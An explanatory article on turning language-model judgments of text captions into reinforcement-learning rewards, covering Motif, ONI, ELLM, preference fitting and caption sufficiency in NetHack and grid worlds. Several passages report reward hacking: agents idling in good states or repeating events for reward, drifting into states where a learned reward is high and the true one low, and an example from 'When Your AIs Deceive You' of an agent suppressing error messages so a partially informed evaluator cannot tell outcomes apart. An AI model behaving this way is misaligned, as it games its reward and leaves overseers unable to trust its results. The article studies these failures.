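# Where the text comes from when language models judge environment states for reward learning

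## How does a language model's reading of text become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated house or a web browser. At each step it receives an observation, which is the part of the environment's state that it can perceive, such as a screen image, a line of text or a few numbers. The agent chooses its next action using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on the observations so far. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

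In many tasks the reward is almost always zero. An agent rewarded only for leaving a locked building learns nothing from picking up the key until it also happens to try the key on the right door. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward for useful intermediate events, and train the agent on a weighted sum of the two rewards or on the intrinsic reward alone. Writing an intrinsic reward by hand requires knowledge of the task, and has to be done again for each new task. A large language model already has much of this knowledge, because people have written that keys open doors and that lava is harmful. It can judge what happened in an environment if something first describes the events in words.

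### The pipeline

A caption is any text that a language model reads in place of an observation or event, and a caption source is whatever produces that text. The judge is the language model that reads and rates the captions.

1. An agent acts in the environment, and the software stores its observations.
2. The caption source supplies a caption for each observation.
3. The judge reads two captions and answers with a preference label: the first is better, the second is better, or neither. In some systems it reads a single caption and marks it good or bad.
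4. A training run fits a reward model, a small neural network, to these labels, so that it can give any observation a score.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on the scores, with or without the environment's own reward.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, followed these steps in the dungeon game NetHack. They drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million stored observations and had the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 compare the game's printed messages. The prompt asked the model to recall what it knew of NetHack and analyse both messages before choosing. Given "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone.", it chose the first, explaining that a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The label is defensible, but the reasoning is wrong because a staircase up leads away from the deeper levels. Given an empty message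 and "It's solid stone.", it answered that neither was better. The model never chose a move or needed to know which moves exist. This approach assumes that evaluating is often easier than acting.

The judge can make mistakes even when the text is complete. In an experiment in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the judge read each path through a small grid world as a list of positions, along with the goal's position. Open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters labelled pairs of paths poorly, mainly because they miscounted the visits to the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write a short program to count them, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly.

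### Four sources, two kinds of caption

Suppose an agent in a game opens a locked chest with a key. The key breaks in the lock, and the chest contains a coil of rope. Some environments print text for their human players or users, and the built-in message here might be "Your key snaps!" A template captioner is hand-written code that reads the simulator's internal state and fills in a fixed sentence, such as "You see: chest (open), rope. You hold: nothing." A learned captioner, a model trained on labelled examples from this environment, might write "the player opens a chest". A general vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, might describe the screen as "a small figure beside an open box with a brown snake in it". A judge instructed to favour agents that find climbing equipment could use only the template caption, because none of the other texts mentions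 the rope. Given only the built-in message, it would judge the event to be bad.

The four examples also differ in whether they describe a situation or a change. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, formally distinguish a state captioner, which takes one observation and returns text describing the situation at that moment, from a transition captioner, which takes an observation, an action and the next observation and returns text describing what changed. The open chest and the supposed snake are state captions, while the snapped key and the opened chest are transition captions. NetHack's messages include both kinds. "You kill the newt!" describes a change, and "You see here a runed dagger." describes a situation.

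A state caption stays true while the agent stands still, so the agent can keep collecting a reward based on it without doing anything. A transition caption produces a reward when the event happens, but an agent may then learn to repeat the event for more reward, for example by closing a chest and opening it again.

### From preference labels to scores

Preference labels are answers about pairs, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for each observation. The standard bridge is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which can then be any number, gives

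P(o1 preferred to o2) = exp r(o1) / (exp r(o1) + exp r(o2))

where o1 and o2 are the two observations. Take a judge that prefers one text 90% of the time. The odds are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. In this model the odds equal the exponential of the score gap, so the gap is ln 9, about 2.2. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 99% preference gives ln 99, about 4.6.

Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference, so scores of 3.2 and 1.0 fit a judge who prefers the first option 90% of the time exactly as well as scores of 0 and −2.2. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep networks, with people as judges. They compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because the zero point is arbitrary, they shift and rescale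 the scores before the agent trains on them, as do Klissarov and colleagues.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the judge's actual answers probable. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the current scores do. For one pair it is

loss = −[ y1 · ln P(o1 preferred to o2) + y2 · ln P(o2 preferred to o1) ]

and training lowers its average over all pairs. If the judge chose the first text, y1 is 1 and y2 is 0; if it chose the second, the values swap. Say that the reward model gives the first text a 90% chance. If the judge did choose it, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and little changes. If the judge chose the other, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3, and training pushes the two scores towards each other much harder.

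For the answer "neither", Klissarov and colleagues in effect set both y1 and y2 to one half. The loss on such a pair is about 1.2 when the reward model gives one option a 90% chance of being preferred, and falls to its minimum of about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, so a "neither" label pulls the scores together. Other researchers discard these pairs. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model compares stretches of simulated traffic and labels a pair 0 when it is not confident, which excludes the pair from the reward model's training data. Christiano's human judges had separate buttons for "equally good", which gave the half-and-half target, and "cannot compare", which removed the pair.

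When the judge reads captions, the choice between a half-and-half target and discarding the pair matters, because a judge may answer "neither" either when two events are equally good or when the captions omit whatever would tell them apart. In the second case, the half-and-half target wrongly teaches the reward model that the two situations are worth the same. Discarding every such pair avoids this error but also loses the real ties. Statistical models that account for ties don't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide whether a "neither" is a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two such models, extensions of Bradley-Terry from 1967 and 1970 that give a tie its own probability. In work on video generation, *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that a version with ties keeps the scores of tied pairs close together, where the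 plain model often leaves sizeable gaps.

The formula also makes assumptions that real preferences often violate, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns. One is that each item has a single score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one item beats the other. If text A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the score differences add up to 4.4, and the formula predicts that A beats C about 99% of the time, but a language model's judgments need not match that prediction.

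If a judge gives the same answer every time, no finite gap between the scores fits best, because widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more. The size of the gap then depends partly on how long training lasted. Christiano and colleagues guarded against overconfidence by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted preference at or below 95%. When a language model is the judge, the order of the scores is probably more reliable than the distances between them.

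### Why a reward model stands in for the judge

In small environments, some systems ask the judge about every observation. Larger environments produce observations far too fast for this. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, built a system called ONI in which the judge labels NetHack captions while the agent trains. Their agent took about two billion steps over 19 to 20 hours, or about 30,000 a second. In the same time, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, running on its own graphics processor, labelled about 810,000 captions, equivalent to roughly 0.04% of the steps. At that pace, labelling every step separately would take about five and a half years. People are even slower. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds for each comparison, and the method became practical because labels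 on less than 1% of the agent's interactions were enough.

Because captions repeat, past labels can be stored in a table and reused. Zheng and colleagues tested this with captions labeled individually as "helpful" or "unhelpful", and gave no reward for captions not yet in the table. On most tasks, the agent with the table performed nearly as well as one with a trained reward model. When they kept only one label in a hundred, the agent with the table did far worse, while the agent with the reward model still performed well, because a network can give a sensible score to a new caption that resembles one it has seen.

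The score usually needs adjusting before it can serve as a reward. Klissarov and colleagues set the lower half of the scores to zero, to suppress noise from doubtful labels, and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current episode. A message's second appearance therefore gives an eighth of the reward of its first, and its third gives a twenty-seventh. Without this division, the agent looped endlessly, pursuing objects that its actions did not allow it to use. The division also reduces both problems described above, idling in a good state and repeating a good event.

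### Rewarding similarity to a stated goal

Captions can produce a reward without any preference labels. In the method of Du and colleagues, which they call ELLM, a language model reads a state caption and proposes goals, such as chopping down a tree. After each action, a second model turns the transition caption and the goal into lists of numbers, or embeddings, and the software computes the cosine of the angle between them:

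similarity = E(caption) · E(goal) / (‖E(caption)‖ ‖E(goal)‖)

Here E is the embedding. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward; otherwise it receives no reward. When there are several goals, the reward is based on the goal with the highest similarity.

A similarity reward depends on how closely the caption resembles the goal, whereas a preference judge can infer likely consequences from the caption. With a similarity reward for the goal "open the chest", the caption "the player opens a chest" should score high and "Your key snaps!" low, although both describe the same event.

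The evidence so far favours preference labels. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of getting a reward from a language model: preference labels, direct numerical scores, reward functions written as code, and similarity. The tests covered web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Only preference labels gave useful rewards in every domain, and similarity did worst overall.

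Some of that gap may come from details other than the comparison. Zheng and colleagues built a similarity reward that needs less computation, adding up word embeddings, and divided it by the same cubed count. It nearly matched the judge-based methods on the standard NetHack tasks, but had no success without the division. It also failed when the wording of the goal mattered. An agent trained to collect gold and avoid killing behaved almost identically to one trained to do the reverse. This weakness is expected from adding up word embeddings and need not carry over to better text encoders.

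### Three places where a caption can enter

A method described as using captions may give them to the judge, to the reward model as input, or to the policy as part of its observations. The systems below differ in what each of these three receives. The last, *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025), keeps the preference labels and the loss but shows the judge pairs of images.

| System | The judge reads | The reward model takes | The policy sees |
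|---|---|---|---|
| Klissarov and colleagues, Motif | game message | game message | message, status line, part of the screen |
| Zheng and colleagues, ONI with pairs | game message | message and game state | message, status line, map |
| Zheng and colleagues, ONI with single labels | game message | game message | message, status line, map |
| Du and colleagues, ELLM | state caption, to propose goals | no reward model; transition caption against goal | screen image and state caption |
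| Sancaktar and colleagues, SENSEI | images | images | images |

The text given to the policy is the easiest to overlook. Du and colleagues found that agents did better when they received the state caption along with the screen image than when they received the image alone, whichever reward they trained on. Text can help an agent by making the world easier to perceive, so an experiment that gives captions to only one agent will overstate the benefit of that agent's reward. Du and colleagues avoided this by giving the text to the rival methods too.

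When two different situations have the same caption, a reward model that takes only the caption as input must give them the same score. A model that also takes the game state could tell them apart, but the judge's labels provide no basis for doing so. Klissarov and colleagues automatically label pairs with identical messages "neither", which affects about 5 to 10% of their pairs. These pairs don't change their own reward model, which reads only the message and so already scores both the same. If a network also took the screen as input, the same label with a half-and-half target would train it to score the two screens equally.

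## What must a caption contain for a task to be learnable from it?

If the judge's labels depend only on captions, the best-fitting reward is the same for all observations that share a caption. This holds even when the reward model also receives the game state, as in the pairwise version of ONI.

### Why equal captions lead to equal scores

Write c(o) for the caption of observation o. Suppose that the designer draws the two observations in each pair independently from a store, and that the chance of each answer from the judge depends only on c(o1) and c(o2). Let d be the gap between the two scores, r(o1) − r(o2). The cross-entropy loss for one pair is then

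ln(1 + exp(−d)) if the judge prefers the first observation,

ln(1 + exp(d)) if the judge prefers the second,

and the mean of the two for a "neither" with a half-and-half target. Each of these curves bends upwards everywhere, which makes it strictly convex: the average loss over several different gaps is always higher than the loss at their average.

Suppose we replace each observation's score under any reward function with the average score of all observations that have the same caption, weighting each by how often it occurs in the store. The judge receives the same captions for every pair in which the first caption is a and the second is b, so the same mixture of loss curves applies to all these pairs. The replacement keeps their average score gap the same and makes every individual gap equal to it. By convexity, the average loss falls unless the observations with caption a already had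 equal scores and so did those with caption b. A reward function that gives different scores to observations with the same caption therefore never achieves the lowest average loss.

For example, two equally common screens have the caption "The door is open", a third has "The door is shut", and the judge always prefers the open door. If one open-door screen scores the same as the third and the other scores 2 points higher, the losses are 0.69 and 0.13, which average 0.41. If both score 1 point higher than the third, each loss is 0.31.

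Real training only approximates this. If one open-door screen happens to be compared only with low-scoring screens and the other only with high-scoring ones, their scores can differ, and a large network can memorise such accidents. The difference then comes from the choice of pairs, not from the fact that the caption omits. If the captioner describes the same scene differently each time, the result applies to any two observations that are equally likely to produce each caption.

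Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a closely related result about human evaluators. In their model, the agent sees everything, while the person who compares its attempts sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. Standard preference learning then gives each attempt the average of its possible true values, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software, and the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The person's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two outcomes, and even a learning algorithm given the person's exact beliefs could not tell the two values apart.

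Some uncertainty about a reward is harmless. Potential shaping, for instance, changes the total reward of every attempt by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same. But Lang and colleagues show that the uncertainty left by missing observations can change which policy is best, and an agent may learn to exploit it.

### A door and a key

Suppose an environment has four states, because a door is open or shut and the agent holds a key or doesn't. The caption is "The door is open" or "The door is shut", and never mentions the key.

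The four states form six pairs. For the task "open the door", four pairs matter because the door is open in exactly one of the two states. In all four, the captions contain enough information to identify the better state. In the other two pairs, the door is in the same position in both states, so "neither" is the right answer. The agent can therefore learn this task from these captions.

The four pairs that matter for the task "get the key" are those in which the agent holds the key in exactly one of the two states. The table shows the labels from a judge that prefers open doors when it has no information about the key.

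| State with the key | State without the key | Label from door-only captions | Label from captions with door and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| door open | door open | neither | right |
| door shut | door shut | neither | right |
| door open | door shut | right | right |
| door shut | door open | wrong | right |

With door-only captions, two of the four pairs are ties, one label is right and one is wrong. Counting a tie as half right, the judge scores 50%, which is chance. A judge that prefers shut doors would swap the right and wrong labels, and one that always answers "neither" would produce four ties, so both would also score 50%. A more capable language model would do no better. The two remaining pairs, in which only the door differs, make the reward model worse by also training it to prefer open doors. The trained agent would open the door and leave the key on the floor.

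If the caption becomes "The door is open. You hold the key.", all four states have different captions. The judge can now label all four key pairs correctly, and it can still do so for the four door pairs if it ignores the key when the task is only to open the door.

### Sufficiency depends on the task

The example suggests a general condition. A caption is sufficient for a task if any two observations with the same caption are equally good for that task:

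if c(o1) = c(o2), then u(o1) = u(o2)

where u(o) is how good the observation really is for the task. A pair that breaks this rule is a caption collision. The door-only caption has no collisions for "open the door" and two for "get the key". Similarly, a list of the objects in view may be sufficient for finding a sapling, but not for planting saplings in a row, because it gives no positions.

If the captions don't meet this condition, no reward learned from them can be right for every observation. Meeting it doesn't guarantee success, because the judge must also interpret the text correctly. For example, the language models that miscounted visits to a goal in a grid world did so even though they had a complete record of every position.

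Researchers in reinforcement learning have long asked which details an agent can safely ignore. A state abstraction treats a group of states as a single state. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarise their 2006 results on five kinds of abstraction. The strictest preserves the immediate rewards and the probabilities of what happens next. The others preserve less: the value of each action under every policy, the value of each action under the best policy, the best action with its value, or the best action alone. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Planning on the merged states finds an optimal policy with the first four kinds, but may not with the last.

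Their example is a grid world with four variables, which are horizontal position, vertical position, a colour and a counter. The agent can ignore the counter. The colour changes the cost of one action but not which action is best, so planning works without it. The horizontal position alone is enough to determine the best action in every state, but planning with only that variable produces a worse policy.

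A caption written for the judge can leave out more than these abstractions can, because the policy still sees the full observation. The caption only has to preserve what the reward depends on, not how the world responds to actions. What it must preserve therefore varies with the judge's instructions. Suppose the door is locked and the key opens it. If the judge should reward only success, the door-only caption is sufficient for "open the door", but the agent has to discover the use of the key by chance. If the judge should also reward progress, holding the key makes a state better, and the door-only caption produces collisions because it omits the key.

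In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of evidence is better than another for every decision. An experiment here produces a random result whose probabilities depend on which hypothesis is true. One experiment is more informative than another if seeing its result lets a person do at least as well in every decision problem. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever a procedure that sees only the first experiment's result can simulate the second's. He proved the converse for two hypotheses in the same paper, and the general version followed in 1953.

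Deleting a sentence turns the door-and-key caption into the door-only caption, so the longer caption is at least as informative for every task. A door-only caption and a key-only caption can't be ranked this way, since each is sufficient for a task that the other isn't. Which of two caption sources is better therefore often depends on the task. Like deleting a sentence, captioning an image can't add information about the scene, but a template that reads the simulator's internal state can include facts that never appear on screen. The theorem assumes the reader makes the best possible use of the evidence. Language models don't always do so, and in practice a longer caption can lead to worse labels.

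### Correlated facts, past events and exploration

The count for the door and key treated all four states as equally common, which is rarely true of stored data. Suppose earlier agents usually opened the door with the key and kept holding it. In 45% of the stored observations, the door is open and the agent has the key. In another 45%, the door is shut and the agent doesn't have the key. The other two combinations make up 5% each. Among random pairs that differ in whether the agent holds the key, the judge that prefers open doors gives the right label for 81%, the wrong label for 1% and "neither" for 18%. "Get the key" therefore seems quite learnable from the door-only caption, and a test on more data from the same store would give similar results.

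The agent may then discover that it can kick the door open and earn the full reward without touching the key. Its behaviour would then break the correlation the labels relied on. A correlation enforced by the environment's rules is safer to use than one that only reflects how earlier agents behaved.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a well-known case from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the same problem in rewards learned from preferences. Irrelevant features, noisy labels and partial views of the state could all make it worse. Agents trained on a mistaken reward tended to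 move away from the data the reward was learned from, into situations where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

Captions of a single moment also leave out the past. "The door is shut" applies equally to a door that the agent never touched and to one that it opened, walked through and closed, so a judge can't use it to teach "close the door behind you". Transition captions record events but not their lasting effects. Ten steps after "You drop the key", no caption mentions that the key is gone. Klissarov and colleagues shrink the reward for repeated messages by counting them over the episode, which can discourage repetition, but the judge still receives none of the history.

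Comparing whole sequences can help. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, a silent log could mean that an agent installed a software library or skipped the step. The person's choices between sequences still determine the true values up to a constant, because each sequence's total must be the sum of the rewards for its individual states. But the learning algorithm can recover those values only if it knows how the person interprets silence. The standard method doesn't account for this, and it chose the wrong behaviour in their tests.

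Captions can contain less information when the reward only encourages exploration than when it defines the task. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) rewarded agents in a simulated city for reaching scenes with unfamiliar captions. The captions generally described the object in front of the agent, and many places shared a caption, so they were insufficient for any task that required the agent to know its location. The agents still covered up to three times as much of the city as agents rewarded for unfamiliar visual features. When an environment also gives its own reward for success, an incomplete caption does less harm because that reward still defines the goal.

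### Why leaving out detail can help

Giving different screens the same caption can also be useful. If a caption omits the colour of the walls, screens that differ only in wall colour tend to get the same score, so the reward model is unlikely to learn a preference for red walls. Each label also covers more of the data. The four door-and-key captions form six pairs. Adding ten irrelevant yes-or-no facts could produce 4,096 captions and about 8.4 million pairs, and the judge would have to read far more to get the same two useful facts.

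The early evidence for this benefit comes from exploration research that involved no judge. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) described an agent that starts in a kitchen and has to make an omelette. A reward for visiting new places sends it through every room, when it should stay in the kitchen and use the stove. They modified two existing exploration methods. In the first, a second network sets goals for the agent, and they changed these goals from map coordinates to messages such as "go to the red door". In the second, the agent earns a reward for moving to less familiar states, and they added a reward for less familiar messages. Across 13 tasks in grid worlds and small NetHack levels, adding language improved performance by 47% for the first method and 85% for the second.

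Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary number to test whether its meaning mattered. The results were nearly as good, which suggests that most of the benefit came from treating many states as the same. Real wording still improved the goal-setting method by 32%, but it made no significant difference to the other method. A language model judge needs the words because it can't apply what it learned about keys in training to an arbitrary number.

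The gains tended to grow with the size of the environment, since the number of states increased while the number of messages stayed about the same. On a medium version of a task that requires killing a monster with a wand, the original goal-setting method did better than the language version, but it learned nothing on the hard version.

Grouping states is not enough, because most messages are irrelevant to any given task. The grid worlds had 652 possible messages, and a task needed 6 to 12 of them on average. An agent that received a fixed reward for every message failed to learn. Mu's methods selected messages by difficulty or novelty, while a preference-based system leaves this selection to the judge. Captions can also be too sparse, as message novelty alone worked less well than message and state novelty combined.

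A caption has to leave out the right details, because what it omits determines which states share it. Tam and colleagues tested whether this grouping matters. For an agent that seeks new images, every frame of random static on a television is new, but a person would describe all of them as "a TV with no signal". In a simulated house, agents learned to lift objects 33% faster when novelty was based on captions instead of images. The researchers then compared real captions with shuffled ones, using a different method that rewards an agent when a network fails to predict the caption of what it sees. The shuffled captions occurred about as often as the real ones, but a fixed random mapping assigned them to groups of visually similar scenes. Agents with shuffled captions still learned to lift objects faster than agents that used image novelty, but they failed at the harder tasks of putting one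 object on another and finding a hidden toy, where real captions worked better.

More recently, *Gym-V* (2026) compared agents given only images with agents also given captions. Captions improved learning in all four environments tested. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the agent with only images made little progress, while the agent with captions soon came close to the best possible result. These captions went to the policy, not the judge, and supplemented the images instead of replacing them. Still, the results suggest that a model can struggle to use a fact present in an image until it also receives that fact as text.

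### Checks before training

A designer can test captions before training an agent. The designer first lists the facts the task depends on, then collects pairs of observations where the better one is known from the simulator's internal state or a person's inspection. The collision rate is the share of these pairs in which both observations have the same caption. If ties count as half right, the judge's accuracy on these pairs can't exceed one minus half the collision rate.

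The collision rate depends strongly on the choice of pairs. In the example with correlated data, the door-only caption collides on 18% of random pairs that differ in whether the agent holds the key, but on 100% of pairs that differ only in that. Pairs that differ in only one relevant fact expose the problem much more clearly, so a good test set includes them. The set can be small, because if 100 randomly chosen pairs of a given kind produce no collisions, the true collision rate for that kind is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

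The closest published figure to a collision rate for NetHack comes from Klissarov and colleagues, who labelled 5 to 10% of all pairs "neither" and found that these pairs had identical messages. It isn't a collision rate because it counts genuine ties together with pairs that differ in an important way. It also depends on the sample, which must have favoured screens with messages. Only about 10 to 20% of NetHack screens show a message, so if the pairs had been drawn evenly from all screens, both messages would be empty in roughly 64 to 81% of pairs.

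Counting identical captions works for templates and built-in messages, which reuse the same wording. A vision-language model may describe the same room in different words every time, and two different captions can both omit the key. A better test for such captions is to give a text-only model only the caption and ask it questions about the relevant facts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind, *CaptionQA*, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. They removed questions that a model could answer too often without the image, and added the option "Cannot answer from the caption" to all except yes-or-no questions. Choosing this option scores slightly higher than a random guess would on average, so a caption that omits a fact scores better than one that misleads. This distinction also matters in reward learning, where an omission tends to produce a tie and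 an invented fact can produce a wrong label.

GPT-5 got close to 98% right when it answered from the images, and its accuracy fell by about 9 points when it had only its own captions. The loss was 13.8 points on images for robotics and similar tasks, and 41.8 points for the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Increasing the average caption from 21 to 317 words improved scores by 33.8 points, but a further increase to 471 words added only 0.35. Giving the captioning model a list of the kinds of facts to cover usually made its captions worse, because models often filled in the list like a form and left out details. A designer who adds a required fact to the prompt should therefore test the captions again.

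In this kind of test, the captioning model normally isn't given the questions, and *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) also follows this rule. The answering model needs a separate check, because it may guess. In about 93% of cases without a caption, the model that Yang and colleagues chose responded that it couldn't answer.

A final check is to run the whole pipeline on events with a known outcome. *Reward-Zero* (2026) did this with 18 transitions from robot tasks, each of which was a step forward. Its captioning model often reported false progress, for example by describing a peg as "partially inserted" when it was still lying on the table. Comparing the image directly with the goal text identified progress more reliably. However, even a method that got all 18 cases right could have a true error rate as high as 15%. A fuller test would add transitions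 in which nothing relevant changed, to measure how often the pipeline rewards progress that didn't happen.

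## What do a game's own messages tell the judge, and what do they omit?

Built-in messages are the easiest captions to obtain, because the makers of the environment have already written them. But the makers wrote for players who could see the rest of the screen, so they had little reason to describe what was already visible. Most of the evidence about how well a judge can do with such text comes from one game, NetHack.

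### NetHack and its message line

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that runs in a text terminal. The player descends through more than 50 levels to find an amulet, then carries it back out. The game generates new levels for each attempt, and an expert usually needs tens of thousands of turns to win. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) connected the game to reinforcement learning software without changing its rules.

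At each step, the environment gives the agent a map of 21 rows and 79 columns, the character's inventory, numbers including coordinates, health, hunger and dungeon level, and the current message. The message appears at the top of the screen and is the only part of the observation written in ordinary sentences. On most turns it is blank. Otherwise, it usually reports what has just happened to the character, but it can also be a question, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?", or an error notice, such as "Unknown command 'M'."

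Some messages describe events fully enough for a judge to follow them without seeing the map. In an example from Küttler and colleagues, a figurine turns into a powerful monster that blinds and kills the character, whose medallion then brings them back to life and crumbles. But when the character steps into a room full of sleeping monsters, the map changes and the message line may stay empty.

Küttler and colleagues also defined several tasks. In the score task, the reward is the increase in the game's own score. In the staircase task, the agent has to find the stairs to the next level, and in the oracle task it has to find a character called the Oracle, who lives deeper in the dungeon. Other tasks reward collecting gold, eating, or scouting, which means uncovering unseen parts of the map.

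### Motif: a reward from messages alone

Motif (Klissarov et al., 2023) used only the message line as its caption. Its stored observations came from agents learning to maximise the game score. The researchers recorded 100 games every 100 million steps of training, over ten training runs, so the dataset included both clumsy and competent play. They prompted the judge to prefer agents that increase the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

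When Llama 2 gave no clear choice, the software prompted it once more and dropped the pair if the second answer was also unusable. On their code page, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 72 GPU hours to label 100,000 pairs, so all 500,000 would take about 360. They expect 100,000 pairs to be enough to roughly reproduce most of the results. The reward model processes the message one character at a time.

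An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. According to Küttler and colleagues, the score depends on how deep the character has gone, how many enemies it has killed, how much gold it has collected and what it has learned about magical items, among other things. The score suits these captions because kills and gold usually produce a message when they count towards it. A high score isn't the same as progress towards winning, so *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also reports a separate measure of progress, based on games by human players.

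The staircase tasks were harder because the agent received a reward only on reaching the second, third or fourth level. For the second level, Motif learned faster than random network distillation, a standard method that rewards unfamiliar observations, but its final success rate was lower. For the third and fourth levels, agents never succeeded with the task reward alone or with the novelty reward added, while Motif made significant progress on both, even without the task reward. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the oracle task without human demonstrations. Motif succeeded about 30% of the time when it also had the task reward, though mostly because the agent hallucinated the Oracle instead of reaching it.

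The judge's reading of the messages contributed to these results. Klissarov and colleagues also trained an agent that earned the same reward for every message, and it was not competitive. The success rate on the task of reaching the third level also rose when they used larger versions of Llama 2 as the judge, going from 7 billion to 13 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The messages the judge scored highest, such as "The door opens.", "With great effort you move the boulder.", "You find a hidden door." and "You kill the cave spider!", explain much of the agent's behaviour. Opening a door has no value in itself, but the judge had presumably learned from human writing that doors lead to new places. The agent therefore earned a reward before it discovered anything, which makes learning much easier than if the reward came several rooms later.

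The list also contains mistakes. The highly preferred messages include "It's a wall" and a message about a monster's bite. The judge was generally biased towards longer messages. Two of the preferred messages are questions about whether to eat a corpse, which the game displays before the character eats. Rewarding these questions rewards the agent for standing on the corpse, whether or not it chooses to eat.

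Several of the lowest-scoring messages are about kicking a kitten, the character's pet, or attacking it and missing. The game's score gives an agent a reason to kill its pet, and the agent trained on the score did so in 99.4% of games. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed it in 33.4%, although the figure varied widely between runs. This difference depends on the game's messages mentioning the kitten.

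### What happened to the blank messages?

The pairs that Klissarov and colleagues labelled must have favoured screens with messages, because only 5 to 10% of the pairs were identical. If a share b of the sampled screens was blank, then b² of the pairs compared two blanks. Two blanks are identical, so b² can be no more than 0.05 to 0.10, which limits b to about 22 to 32%. At least two thirds of the sampled screens must therefore have had a message.

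Neither the paper, which describes the pairs as a random sample, nor the code page explains why. The most likely explanation is that the researchers removed most of the blank screens before forming the pairs. Anyone who repeated the method by sampling from all screens would get only 5,000 to 20,000 pairs with a message on both sides, out of 500,000. In a separate test, Motif's performance collapsed when the researchers cut the data to a few tens of thousands of pairs, although those cuts also made the data less varied.

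A designer who uses built-in messages therefore has to decide how often to show the judge a blank one. Too many blanks waste most of the labels, while too few leave the reward model with little evidence about the caption the agent will encounter most often. Zheng and colleagues later had too few blanks in ONI, their system in which the judge labels captions while the agent trains. When they stored each distinct message only once and drew pairs from that list, the list stopped growing at about 70,000 messages, so only about one pair in 35,000 included the blank. The agent failed to learn with this list, but it did learn when they kept the duplicates.

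They attribute this to the need for reliable scores on common messages, and the blank message is the most common. That is plausible because this version of ONI gives a reward only for scores above a running average over the agent's experience, and blank messages dominate that experience. A badly estimated score for the blank message would shift the average and change which other messages earn a reward.

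### MaestroMotif: two added numbers and a longer view

A general sense of good play was enough for the score task, but some agents have to follow more specific instructions. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, trained an agent in five skills, each with its own reward:

- The Discoverer explores the current level, fights monsters and collects items, without leaving the level.
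- The Descender looks for stairs and goes down.
- The Ascender looks for stairs and goes up.
- The Merchant finds shopkeepers and sells them items.
- The Worshipper uses altars to find out which items are cursed.

In early experiments, the messages alone gave the judge too little context to reward these skills separately. The message "The door opens." fits the Descender and the Ascender equally well, since either may need to get through a door. Motif's results already showed signs of this problem. Compared with a prompt that contained no advice about the game, a prompt for gold led to 106% more gold and a prompt for combat led to 150% more kills, but a prompt for going down led to only 17% more descents. The messages that gained most from the descent prompt included "In what direction?" and "You are lucky! Full moon tonight.", neither of which has much to do with going down.

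That comparison has other possible explanations. Going down may be harder than fighting, and "You descend the stairs." was already near the top of Motif's usual ranking, so it had little room to rise. Still, a message about stairs doesn't include the level number, which appears only in the status line.

The researchers added the character's dungeon level and experience level to the caption. These two numbers alone would still leave a collision, because a character on dungeon level 3 may have just come down from level 2, as the Descender should, or up from level 4, as the Ascender should. The researchers therefore gave the judge the difference between the current state and the state 100 steps earlier, an idea they took from *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023). The text now showed whether the level had risen or fallen, which made it a transition caption that covered 100 steps instead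 of one. The researchers also give the example of a hungry character, whose situation has improved if it was fainting earlier but not if it was full.

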